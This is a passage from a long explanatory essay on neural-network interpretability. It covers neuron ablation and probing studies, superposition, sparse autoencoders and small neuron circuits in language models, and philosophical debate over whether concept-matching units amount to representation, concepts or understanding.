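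| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three collections and slightly raised it on the fourth. On the Stanford sentences, most random sets of 100 neurons also did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Radford and colleagues had found that the neuron was nearly enough by itself, but the other neurons had much of the same information.

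This experiment removed the neuron from the classifier but not from the language model. In a recurrent network, the units' values at one step affect all the units at the next, so the other neurons may carry sentiment partly because of this neuron's earlier values. Testing whether the model needs the neuron would have required ablating it while the model was predicting text.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the last few words of a text had too much influence. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word made little difference to IMDB reviews, which are much longer, but adding ten had a similar effect. This fits the original description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is not the same as a review's overall verdict.

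### Neurons for months and neurons for places

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ablated neurons in a working recurrent network for translation. They ranked the neurons in two ways. For the first, they trained a classifier to predict a linguistic property of each word, such as its part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. For the second, they trained several networks on different data and ranked each neuron by how closely it correlated with its best match in another network.

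Ablating the top 50 neurons in the second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. Ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Ablating neurons that ranked high for linguistic properties did less damage than ablating the top 50 in the second ranking, but more than ablating the bottom 50.

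Leavitt and Morcos thought these results were hard to reconcile with those for the sentiment neuron. One likely reason is that Dalvi's team removed many neurons from a network without retraining it, while Donnelly and Roegiest removed one neuron and then trained a new classifier that could make up for the loss. The translation result is also weaker than it sounds, because removing the linguistic neurons did more damage only when compared with removing neurons already ranked as the least important.

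The number of neurons needed varied widely between properties. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that accounted for the top quarter of the classifier's weight for each property. Months took only a couple and ends of sentences fewer than ten, but nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, and locations were also spread widely. This makes some sense, since there are only twelve months but no fixed number of place names. For one neuron, the ten words that activated it most were "presidential" and the names of nine months.

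A classifier trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the neurons still identified the part of speech of 80.6% of English words, compared with 89.1% for the top tenth and 93.5% for all of them. Part-of-speech information in this network was therefore spread across many neurons, but unevenly.

### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect something in a network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to *k* neurons and lowered *k* from 256 to 1 to see how many neurons a probe needs to detect a concept. They used *features* to mean properties of the text that most people would recognise, and probed for more than 100 of them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

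For some features of the whole context, such as whether a text is in French, one neuron was enough to identify them. Another neuron was active for the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword. Removing such a neuron made the model worse at predicting text of that kind and hardly affected other text. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

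Gurnee and colleagues believe that each of these neurons has a single meaning, but say this is extremely hard to prove. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that it never appears in the text researchers check.

The results for phrases were different. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so it receives "social security" as two tokens and has to combine them to get the phrase's meaning. The researchers looked for neurons that responded to one of 21 such phrases but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

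The summed activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, even though each neuron also responded to many other things, sometimes more strongly. For example, suppose each neuron has an activation of 4 for "social security" and 7 for some other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 12 for "social security" and at most 7 for anything else, although no cut-off on a single neuron would pick out the phrase.

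A probe can also need several neurons to detect a concept even when each neuron is readable. In the Pythia models, different neurons responded to the names of athletes in different sports, so a probe for athletes in general would need several of them. A closer look suggested that these neurons responded to the sports themselves, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. We therefore can't tell whether neurons are mixed just from how many a probe needs.

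### Three features in two neurons

Superposition would explain why the neurons for phrases are mixed. Suppose a layer has only two neurons for three features: French, computer code and recipes. It can't give each feature its own neuron, but it can give each one a direction. The directions are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to one another:

French = (1, 0)

code = (−1/2, √3/2)

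recipe = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To get the reading for a feature, multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. If only French is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for French is then 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for code is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −0.5. The reading for recipes is also −0.5. These two unwanted readings are *interference*, and a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them:

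| Features present | Activations | Readings for French, code, recipe | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it can be recovered exactly, and when two are active, each can be recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the layer's activations are the same as when none are active.

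This is why superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three features is independently present in half of all texts, one in seven texts with any of the features has all three, and in those texts the layer detects none of them. If each is present in 1% of texts, 99% of the texts with any of the features have exactly one. Giving French and code a neuron each would avoid the interference, but the layer would then be unable to detect recipes.

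*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic, reports that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when those features are rarely present. The networks had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

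In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours. Turning negative numbers into zero doesn't remove positive interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes as the harmful kind. The network can deal with it by first subtracting a constant. If it subtracts 0.31 from every reading, the neighbours drop to zero and the feature that is present still reads 0.69. In symbols, the network estimates the features as

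*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the features present, the columns of *W* are their directions, *b* is the constant (−0.31 in this case), and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero.

Larger layers have less interference. If *n* features share *d* neurons, the largest overlap between two of their directions is at least √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three features in two neurons, but only 0.04 for 4,096 features in 512 neurons.

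*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how many features can be present at once before a network of this form misidentifies them. If the directions are well spread out and the features occur at random, the network almost always identifies them correctly up to a number proportional to *d* / log *n*, where *d* is the layer's width and *n* is the total number of features. If it must identify every possible combination correctly, the limit is proportional to √*d*, even for the best-arranged directions. With *n* fixed, a layer four times as wide could therefore represent four times as many features at once in the random case but only twice as many in the worst case. The theorems treat each feature as simply on or off, and they don't show that language models learn a good set of directions.

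The theory fits the probing results fairly well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that interference does more harm when a feature is common, because the feature collides with others on more inputs. We would therefore expect a feature as common and useful as French to get its own neuron, while thousands of rarer phrases share neurons.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition, so they do not prove it. Rotating the made-up layer with one bed unit and one tree unit mixed both units, even though the layer had as many units as features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways besides superposition that a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things.

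### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features lie along directions that are not neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions without already knowing the features. The work on toy models led them to the sparse autoencoder, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

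*a* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

The list *a* has one number for each feature, and usually there are far more features than neurons. Each column of *W*₂ is a feature's direction, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x*. Training lowers

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the features' activations, which can't be negative, so minimizing it favors using few features. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two.

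The two-neuron layer shows why this can favour features over neurons. A text that contains only code gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). To reconstruct them, an autoencoder whose directions lie along the neurons' axes needs 0.5 of (−1, 0) and 0.87 of (0, 1), a total of 1.37. An autoencoder that has learned the direction for code needs only 1 of that direction. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a perfect reconstruction is 0.137 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

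The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. The second autoencoder can lower its loss to 0.0975 by setting the feature to 0.95 instead of 1, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. One alternative, the Top-K autoencoder, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

Anthropic published two influential studies that used this method. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and others split the 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. The texts that most activated each neuron contained no Hebrew, so someone who inspected only those texts would have missed the Hebrew feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and others found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden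 Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

### A distributed code or a new kind of unit

Anthropic's results match what supporters of distributed codes expected, since a feature is a direction that can involve many neurons. But each feature is also a single unit of the autoencoder, and researchers label and test it much as Bau did with the hat unit. A code is local or distributed only relative to some set of units, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to find units that make the code as local as possible.

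The theory of superposition also has something in common with the single-unit view. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests thinking of a trained network as a compressed version of an imaginary, much larger network that has the same features without interference and could have one neuron for each. The overlap between feature directions in the trained network is then noise that comes from fitting those features into fewer neurons.

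Hinton and colleagues thought overlap was useful because it let a network generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas. Superposition supports their argument that a layer can represent more things by sharing units, but not their argument about generalisation. To support that argument, researchers would need to show that related features overlap more than unrelated ones, as the directions for dogs and cats did in Fong and Vedaldi's study of AlexNet.

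An autoencoder learns to reproduce the model's activations with few features, and these may also not be the features the model uses in its calculations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists several known problems with autoencoders: some features never become active, some are duplicates, and some change when researchers repeat the training from different random weights. A feature that appears in only one of those runs is not good evidence of how the model divides the world into concepts.

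*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025, one led by Kantamneni and the other by Wu, as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples, such as simple probes, often do better than sparse autoencoders. The comparison favours the probes because their training labels identify the concept. Still, if the autoencoder had found the model's own unit for a concept, we would expect that unit to do about as well as a direction learned from labels. Where it does clearly worse, the autoencoder has probably missed part of the concept or mixed it with something else.

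### Concepts that need several features

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, asked when one feature can represent a concept and when it takes a group. The features, which they call "neurons", belong to the autoencoder, not to the model it analyses. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and say a group of features represents the concept if all of them are active for exactly those inputs.

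In an autoencoder with the ReLU function, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. One feature can represent a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, a group of features can represent it together, with each feature excluding what lies on one side. Even a group will fail if a non-example lies between the examples, because any flat boundary that excludes it would also exclude some of them.

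The researchers first tested this on artificial data. They scored each match with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. For a concept surrounded by other concepts, the score rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven, none of which needed to be a good detector by itself.

Zhang and colleagues then tested ten kinds of object in photographs and five levels of star rating in Yelp reviews. With ReLU autoencoders, a group of features scored best for 13 of these 15 concepts. When they included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K feature scored best for 12 of the 15. This is weaker evidence for single units than it seems, because a Top-K feature is active only when its value is among the *k* largest. Even a single readable feature can therefore depend on a calculation over the whole set.

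The same researchers tested 36 autoencoders that others had trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. They looked for features that matched the first letter of a token. For each letter, they chose the most specific feature that was active for at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. The one for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect something more like a "b" near the start.

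Other mismatches occurred because one feature was active in place of another, a problem called *absorption*. One feature for "s" failed to activate on 682 tokens that begin with that letter. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead. Looking only at the tokens that activated the "s" feature would not reveal these gaps.

First letters may be an unfairly hard test, because a model that reads whole tokens often has little reason to represent exact spelling. Zhang and colleagues found more sensible structure when they started from the features instead of from human labels. They looked for pairs in which the second feature was still fairly specific but activated on at least 70% of the tokens that activated the first. In 70% of these pairs, the second feature represented a more general category, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. The autoencoders had learned organised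 concepts that were often close to human ones but rarely the same.

Calling a unit "mixed" may be misleading. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's (2026) argument that neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern that people have no word for. Mu and Andreas's unit for things with vertical rails is a small example. But this argument makes the single-unit view harder to refute, because almost any collection of inputs could share an unnamed pattern. One test is whether the proposed pattern predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron.

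### Small groups of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned features partly because they thought that single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to explain much. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. Many used a layer's output after its weights had mixed the neurons together. There is no obvious reason for the axes of this output, or those of the residual stream, to be more meaningful than other directions.

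Arora and colleagues compared the options on grammar. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers looked for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons or features that could do the task while they fixed all the others at their average activations. Their measure of success was

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

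Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. If *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring faithfulness close to 0.

Measuring neurons before the mixing step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating which neurons mattered, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. These neuron circuits performed as well as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, and they didn't require training another network or accepting its reconstruction errors.

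They then traced how a version of the model trained for conversation answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 whose automatic labels seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the neurons in the "state" group had no such effect.

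Arora and colleagues found that a single neuron could also have a large effect. Its label described the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By changing only this neuron's activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. This is much better evidence that a readable unit matters than a label alone. But the neuron was the most influential in a group they had chosen partly for its readable labels, so the result doesn't show how common such neurons are.

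Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded which neurons in each layer most influenced its prediction of the next word. They then identified groups of neurons that were influential together unusually often, and tested each group on new text. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, but removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers did not.

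One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without these neurons, the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six changed the probability of the model's original top choice by 0.42 on average. Removing all the other neurons in those six layers, which have 86,016 in total, except four that are influential in most contexts, changed it by only 0.08.

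Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect because the others compensated, so ablating them one at a time would not have revealed their role. The group is a good example of a sparse code in the model's original neurons, although the test doesn't establish that each neuron has only this role.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other groups, including ones for closing brackets, multiplying numbers and completing the phrase "each other". They also cite work by Feucht and others on 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that perform addition, both in arithmetic and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model therefore uses some small groups of neurons to perform the same operation across different subjects.

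These small groups of neurons leave most of what the model does unexplained. They accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of the new texts, and of at least twelve of the model's 32 layers in only 3.3%. The unexplained behavior may depend on larger patterns of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. The evidence supports the view that small groups of neurons represent some concepts and rules, but there is little evidence about how the model represents the others.

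### Less ambitious explanations

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how a team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of complete understanding and now preferred work it could test on current models. One reason was an Anthropic study in which adding a direction to a model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

This change makes it less important to find one correct set of units, because a direction can help detect or change a behaviour even if it is not one of the model's basic parts. The change doesn't favour neurons over learned features, since either might not give a complete account.

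## What a unit would have to do to show understanding

A direction can be useful to researchers whatever it stands for, but it takes more than usefulness to get from a unit that matches trees to a network that understands trees. The argument needs at least four steps:

1. The unit's activity matches the label "tree", so it carries information about trees.
2. The rest of the network uses that information as information about trees, so the unit represents trees.
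3. A representation of trees is a concept of a tree, or part of one.
4. A network with the concept of a tree understands trees.

Most experiments on interpretable units bear on the first two steps. The last two depend on what concepts and understanding are, which philosophers dispute. Bau's experiments supply much of the evidence for tree units, but they stop well short of the fourth step and do not address "the full real-world idea of a tree".

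### What a network represents, and which part represents it

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a unit or direction, and for something in the input, such as fur or a curve. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, finds both uses in the same influential papers and recommends the distinction between *content* and *vehicle* from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is what it represents, and the vehicle is the thing that does the representing. On a street map, the streets are the content and the printed lines are the vehicle.

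The debate over single units and distributed codes is mainly about how networks encode content. A network with a single unit for trees and a network with a direction for trees across 200 units may represent the same content. Understanding trees presumably depends on that content and on what the network can do with it, so evidence about the encoding bears on understanding only indirectly.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only real level. Likewise, units might be the best description of a network for one purpose, and learned directions the best for another. Some descriptions are still better than others. For example, random directions in AlexNet pick out far fewer objects than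 its units do.

A network may also represent things through the distances between activations, not only through units or directions. Mallory points out in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a transformer's attention heads, which compare the activations for different tokens, can use these distances. A distance can then represent a relation between two things, which someone looking for the meaning of each unit or direction would miss.

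What a unit represents can be harder to identify than the unit itself. Räz (2022) discusses VGG-16's airplane unit in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* Labelled pictures show some of the things that activate it, but the same image patches fit "airplane" and "tube with wings" equally well. The best label on a list can also be wrong if the right one is missing, as with the unit for vertical rails. Räz suggests using several imperfect methods on the same network and trusting a label more when they agree.

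### From carrying information to representing

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding draws these criteria from theories in the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks, not as a full definition.

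Researchers can test the first criterion with a probe. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and H(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty. If half the photographs in a collection show trees, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about trees.

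According to some theories, representing something mostly requires carrying information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that language models face no special barrier to representation on such theories. Its case study is Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A probe can recover the state of the board from the model's activations.

A network can carry information that it never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on versions of a task in which a chosen linguistic property could not help them. Probes still recovered the property reliably. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that how well a probe recovered a property from a language model's activations did not indicate how much removing that property would affect the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues mention that unused information may be left over from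 earlier processing.

Harding's second criterion therefore requires an intervention that removes information about the property and makes the system worse at its task. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activations. Harding's answer is to consider every accurate probe that might plausibly read them in a similar way, for example because it is linear and no bigger than it needs to be. The intervention *a* has to make the predictions of every such probe *g* less certain:

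H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

A probe's uncertainty is 0.29 bits when it gives "tree" a probability of 95%, and 1 bit when it gives 50%. Suppose two units both detect trees. If we set the first to zero, a probe that reads only the second is as certain as before. The intervention therefore fails the condition, and an unchanged output doesn't show whether the network uses the information about trees. Many ablations of single units in image classifiers may fail the condition for this reason.

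The intervention should also not change other information. Suppose a model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in "The man with the children … at us". It may represent both which nouns are singular and which noun is the subject. The same activations can carry both, so trying to erase information about number may also damage information about the subject. A wrong verb would then be misleading, because the error could come from either loss.

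For the third criterion, Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing them to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

If a unit could never be wrong, it would stand for whatever activates it. But errors are hard to identify when it is unclear what the unit represents. When dollar signs on a picture of a dog activated CLIP's finance unit, the activation was an error if the unit represents finance, but not if it represents anything with dollar signs on it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites an argument by Mollo and Millière that training can settle such questions. They argue that training selects internal states for their effects, which gives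 each state a function, and that activity outside that function is an error. This doesn't obviously settle CLIP's case, because the writing in a picture often helps to predict the caption, and training may therefore have selected the unit partly for its response to symbols.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires a representation of a property to carry information that the system can exploit, enable robust behaviour related to the property, and play a causal part in producing that behaviour. There is no separate condition for misrepresentation. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works. Someone who navigates by it uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the supply of ink. Yetman does not require the behaviour to be successful, so the map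 would still represent the streets if its owner always held it the wrong way round and reliably got lost.

By these standards, the 20 tree units in the church generator come close to representing trees, because they match trees and the generator draws fewer trees without them. But the generator has no input picture for these units to be wrong about. If its door units are active in the sky and no door appears, their activity seems more like an instruction that had no effect than a false report. Philosophers distinguish representations that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, from those that the world is supposed to fit, such as plans, and Yetman's account covers only the first kind. Some of the best causal evidence about concept-matching units therefore concerns something like plans for drawing trees. Evidence that a network can recognise trees has to come from classifiers, where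 the causal evidence is more disputed.

### What a concept adds to a representation

An automatic door's electric eye carries information about whether someone is in front of it. The door uses this information to open, and a rolling suitcase can trigger the eye when nobody is there. The eye arguably meets all three of Harding's criteria, but few people would say that the door has a concept of a person.

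Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, treats concepts as mental representations. Some philosophers think mental representations always depend on consciousness. If they are right, no evidence about what a tree unit matches or causes could by itself show that a network has a concept. Boge prefers a more modest account that could apply to animals, on which concepts are fairly stable, open to revision and connected to one another.

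A dog seems to combine representations of particular dogs with representations of roles if it treats one dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats another as a threat. Alex, a parrot, could answer questions about whether objects he had never seen before had the same colour or shape. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels concluded from such cases that nobody can have just one concept. To have the concept of red, an animal also needs concepts of another colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square, that can combine with either colour.

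A tree unit alone can't pass that test. The generator's door units do slightly better, because their effect depends on the surroundings. We don't know whether the generator could combine doors with anything that never appeared with them in its training pictures.

Räz relies on an even less demanding theory, which ties concepts to abilities and requires neither mental states nor consciousness. Someone who has the concept of a cat can pick out cats, which make up the concept's *extension*. They can also draw some of the right inferences, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur, and these inferences are part of the concept's *meaning*. A match between a unit and a set of labels concerns only the extension. Räz finds some evidence of meaning where a network uses one concept for several classes, as VGG-16 uses the concept of an airplane for both airfields and hangars, but concludes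 that our ability to identify a network's concepts is severely limited.

If concepts are abilities, it hardly matters whether a network has a unit for each one, because the abilities belong to the whole network. The most direct way to test for them would then be to examine the network's behaviour, especially in unusual cases. Williams and colleagues think that interpretability researchers neglect such tests, which can reveal the method a system was using by showing how it fails.

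López-Rubio's *Throwing light on black boxes* makes a weaker claim about the units but draws broader conclusions from it. Scene classifiers and GANs develop object units without object labels, so López-Rubio concludes that many visual categories are present in the pictures themselves and that a system can learn them without human instruction or grammar. A unit's category is just the set of pictures, or parts of pictures, that activate it above some threshold, not a full concept.

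On that definition, every unit that is sometimes active enough has a category, but people may not recognise it. For example, at its best threshold, the category of AlexNet's Monarch unit consists almost entirely of things other than monarch butterflies. The claim about human instruction is stronger for GANs than for classifiers, because the classifiers' place labels hint at the objects. But even for GANs, people took the photographs and sorted them by type of scene. The claim about grammar is easier to accept, since neither kind of network processes language.

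### Human concepts without single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) finds solid evidence that neural networks work well, mixed evidence that they learn human concepts, and very weak evidence that they store each concept in a single unit. Researchers often fail to separate these three assumptions.

One piece of evidence for the second assumption is that engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and get good results from little data. The network must therefore have learned something more general than the quirks of its first dataset, though it need not be anything people have a concept for. TCAV provides better evidence. Researchers train a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for pictures that show a chosen concept from those for pictures that don't, which gives them a direction for the concept.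 They then test whether moving along this direction changes the network's predictions. In one image classifier, the direction for red affected predictions of fire engines. But with TCAV, too, it can be unclear what content a direction represents. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, the direction for "basketball" may be one for orange.

The main evidence against the second assumption is that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. A person would go by the animal's shape even if its texture looked slightly odd. Some patterns that networks rely on, such as a sweater's fine texture, do predict the right answer in ordinary pictures, even though people don't use them. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

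For the third assumption, Freiesleben requires a part of a network to be active for instances of the concept. Removing or changing that part must also remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A unit for addition would be active in every addition, and without it the network could no longer do sums it used to get right.

Freiesleben argues that units in image classifiers fail both conditions, but judges some of the evidence too harshly. Freiesleben objects that even the best units in Network Dissection match a concept only "to 30%", because their IoU is about 0.3. But a unit can also score low because its mask is small, not only because it responds to the wrong things. Freiesleben also points out that as many as 37 units in ResNet match airplanes. Removing one unit lowers a classifier's performance on a class by about 8% on average, and Freiesleben infers that removing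 all 37 would probably have little effect on ResNet's ability to detect airplanes.

That inference is a risky guess, because the 37 units may be partial copies of one another. Removing 20 units together left VGG-16 hardly able to recognise ski resorts, so the small effects of removing single units are a poor guide to the effect of removing a group. But those 20 units weren't chosen for matching a concept, so the result doesn't show what would happen with airplanes in ResNet.

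Freiesleben's conclusion about single units is still reasonable, since the trees in the generator's images depended on a group of units and a low IoU is weak evidence that a single unit represents anything. But the definition allows a part of a network to be a combination of units, and small groups come much closer than single units to meeting both conditions. Freiesleben also considers generators more promising than classifiers, because drawing a scene takes a richer set of concepts than sorting scenes into classes.

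Even if a unit met both conditions perfectly, that would not settle whether the network understands anything. Freiesleben uses "represent" in the same sense as when we say that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity. If we change *m*, the predicted force changes as it should, but nobody thinks the equation understands mass.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge calls something in a network a *functional concept proxy* if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks, but not in every task outside that set. The generator's tree units qualify, because ablating them removes trees from its pictures, much as losing the concept of a tree might stop a person from drawing trees. The automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person" too, but its designers put it there, whereas the generator developed its own.

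Boge denies that the tree units amount to a concept, citing defects in the generator's pictures. Some units produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn that smudges belong with beds. Boge argues that if smudges are as meaningful to the generator as beds are, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it, and correlations between pixel patterns explain its pictures equally well.

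This argument is weaker than it looks, because ablating the units that caused such defects improved the pictures. The generator could therefore draw its scenes without those units, and it may have the concept of a bed even if its pictures of beds have defects.

Boge's comparison with Alzheimer's disease gives a better reason for doubt. Patients who have lost a concept tend to fail with the same item whether they have to name it, sort it, match it to a picture or define it. Bau and colleagues could test the generator's trees in only one way, because it only draws. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fit the pattern better, since the model uses them for several subjects.

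Boge also argues that people can keep enriching a concept. A student may at first know little more about epigenetics than that it sounds like genetics, and later connect it with proteins, diabetes and antibiotics. A network trained towards one fixed objective may not be able to do this. The objection is more convincing for a network that generates images of bedrooms than for a language model trained on text about almost everything. Boge accepts that the view that networks have concepts could be much easier to defend for networks with several kinds of input.

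### Understanding without tree units, and tree units without understanding

Suppose a network understands trees, by whatever standard we choose, and has a tree unit in one of its layers. If we rotated that layer's activity and undid the rotation in the next layer, the new network would give all the same answers but would probably have no tree unit. To say that only the first network understands trees, we would have to make understanding depend on which axes the activity lies along, and neither of the two views of concepts gives a reason to do that. So if networks can understand trees at all, they can do so without a tree unit.

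Having units that match concepts is not enough to show understanding. A machine could have a thousand perfect detectors, for trees, roots, leaves and so on, each wired to its own lamp. It would use every match to light a lamp, but nothing in it would connect leaves with trees, so it could not work out that a bare tree in winter had leaves in summer. A real network could also have many concept-matching units and lack some of these connections. To find out whether it does, we would have to study how its units work together.

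### Arguments about language models

These connections are central to the case that Beckmann and Queloz make for understanding in language models. They oppose the view that such models only match statistical patterns of words, or recall answers like a program with an enormous memorised table. Following a long tradition in philosophy, they take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds:

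- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing, such as descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and photographs of it.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them.

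Part of their evidence for the third kind is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After a long period with little visible progress, it suddenly does well on new examples too, usually while becoming simpler inside. The improvement is hard to explain if the network only stores examples.

Their evidence for the first kind comes from learned features, and they think superposition makes it practically impossible to assign concepts to single neurons. They give three reasons for saying Claude 3 Sonnet has something like a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature responds to very different presentations of the bridge, it reaches its highest values only for the bridge, and raising its value makes the model talk about the bridge.

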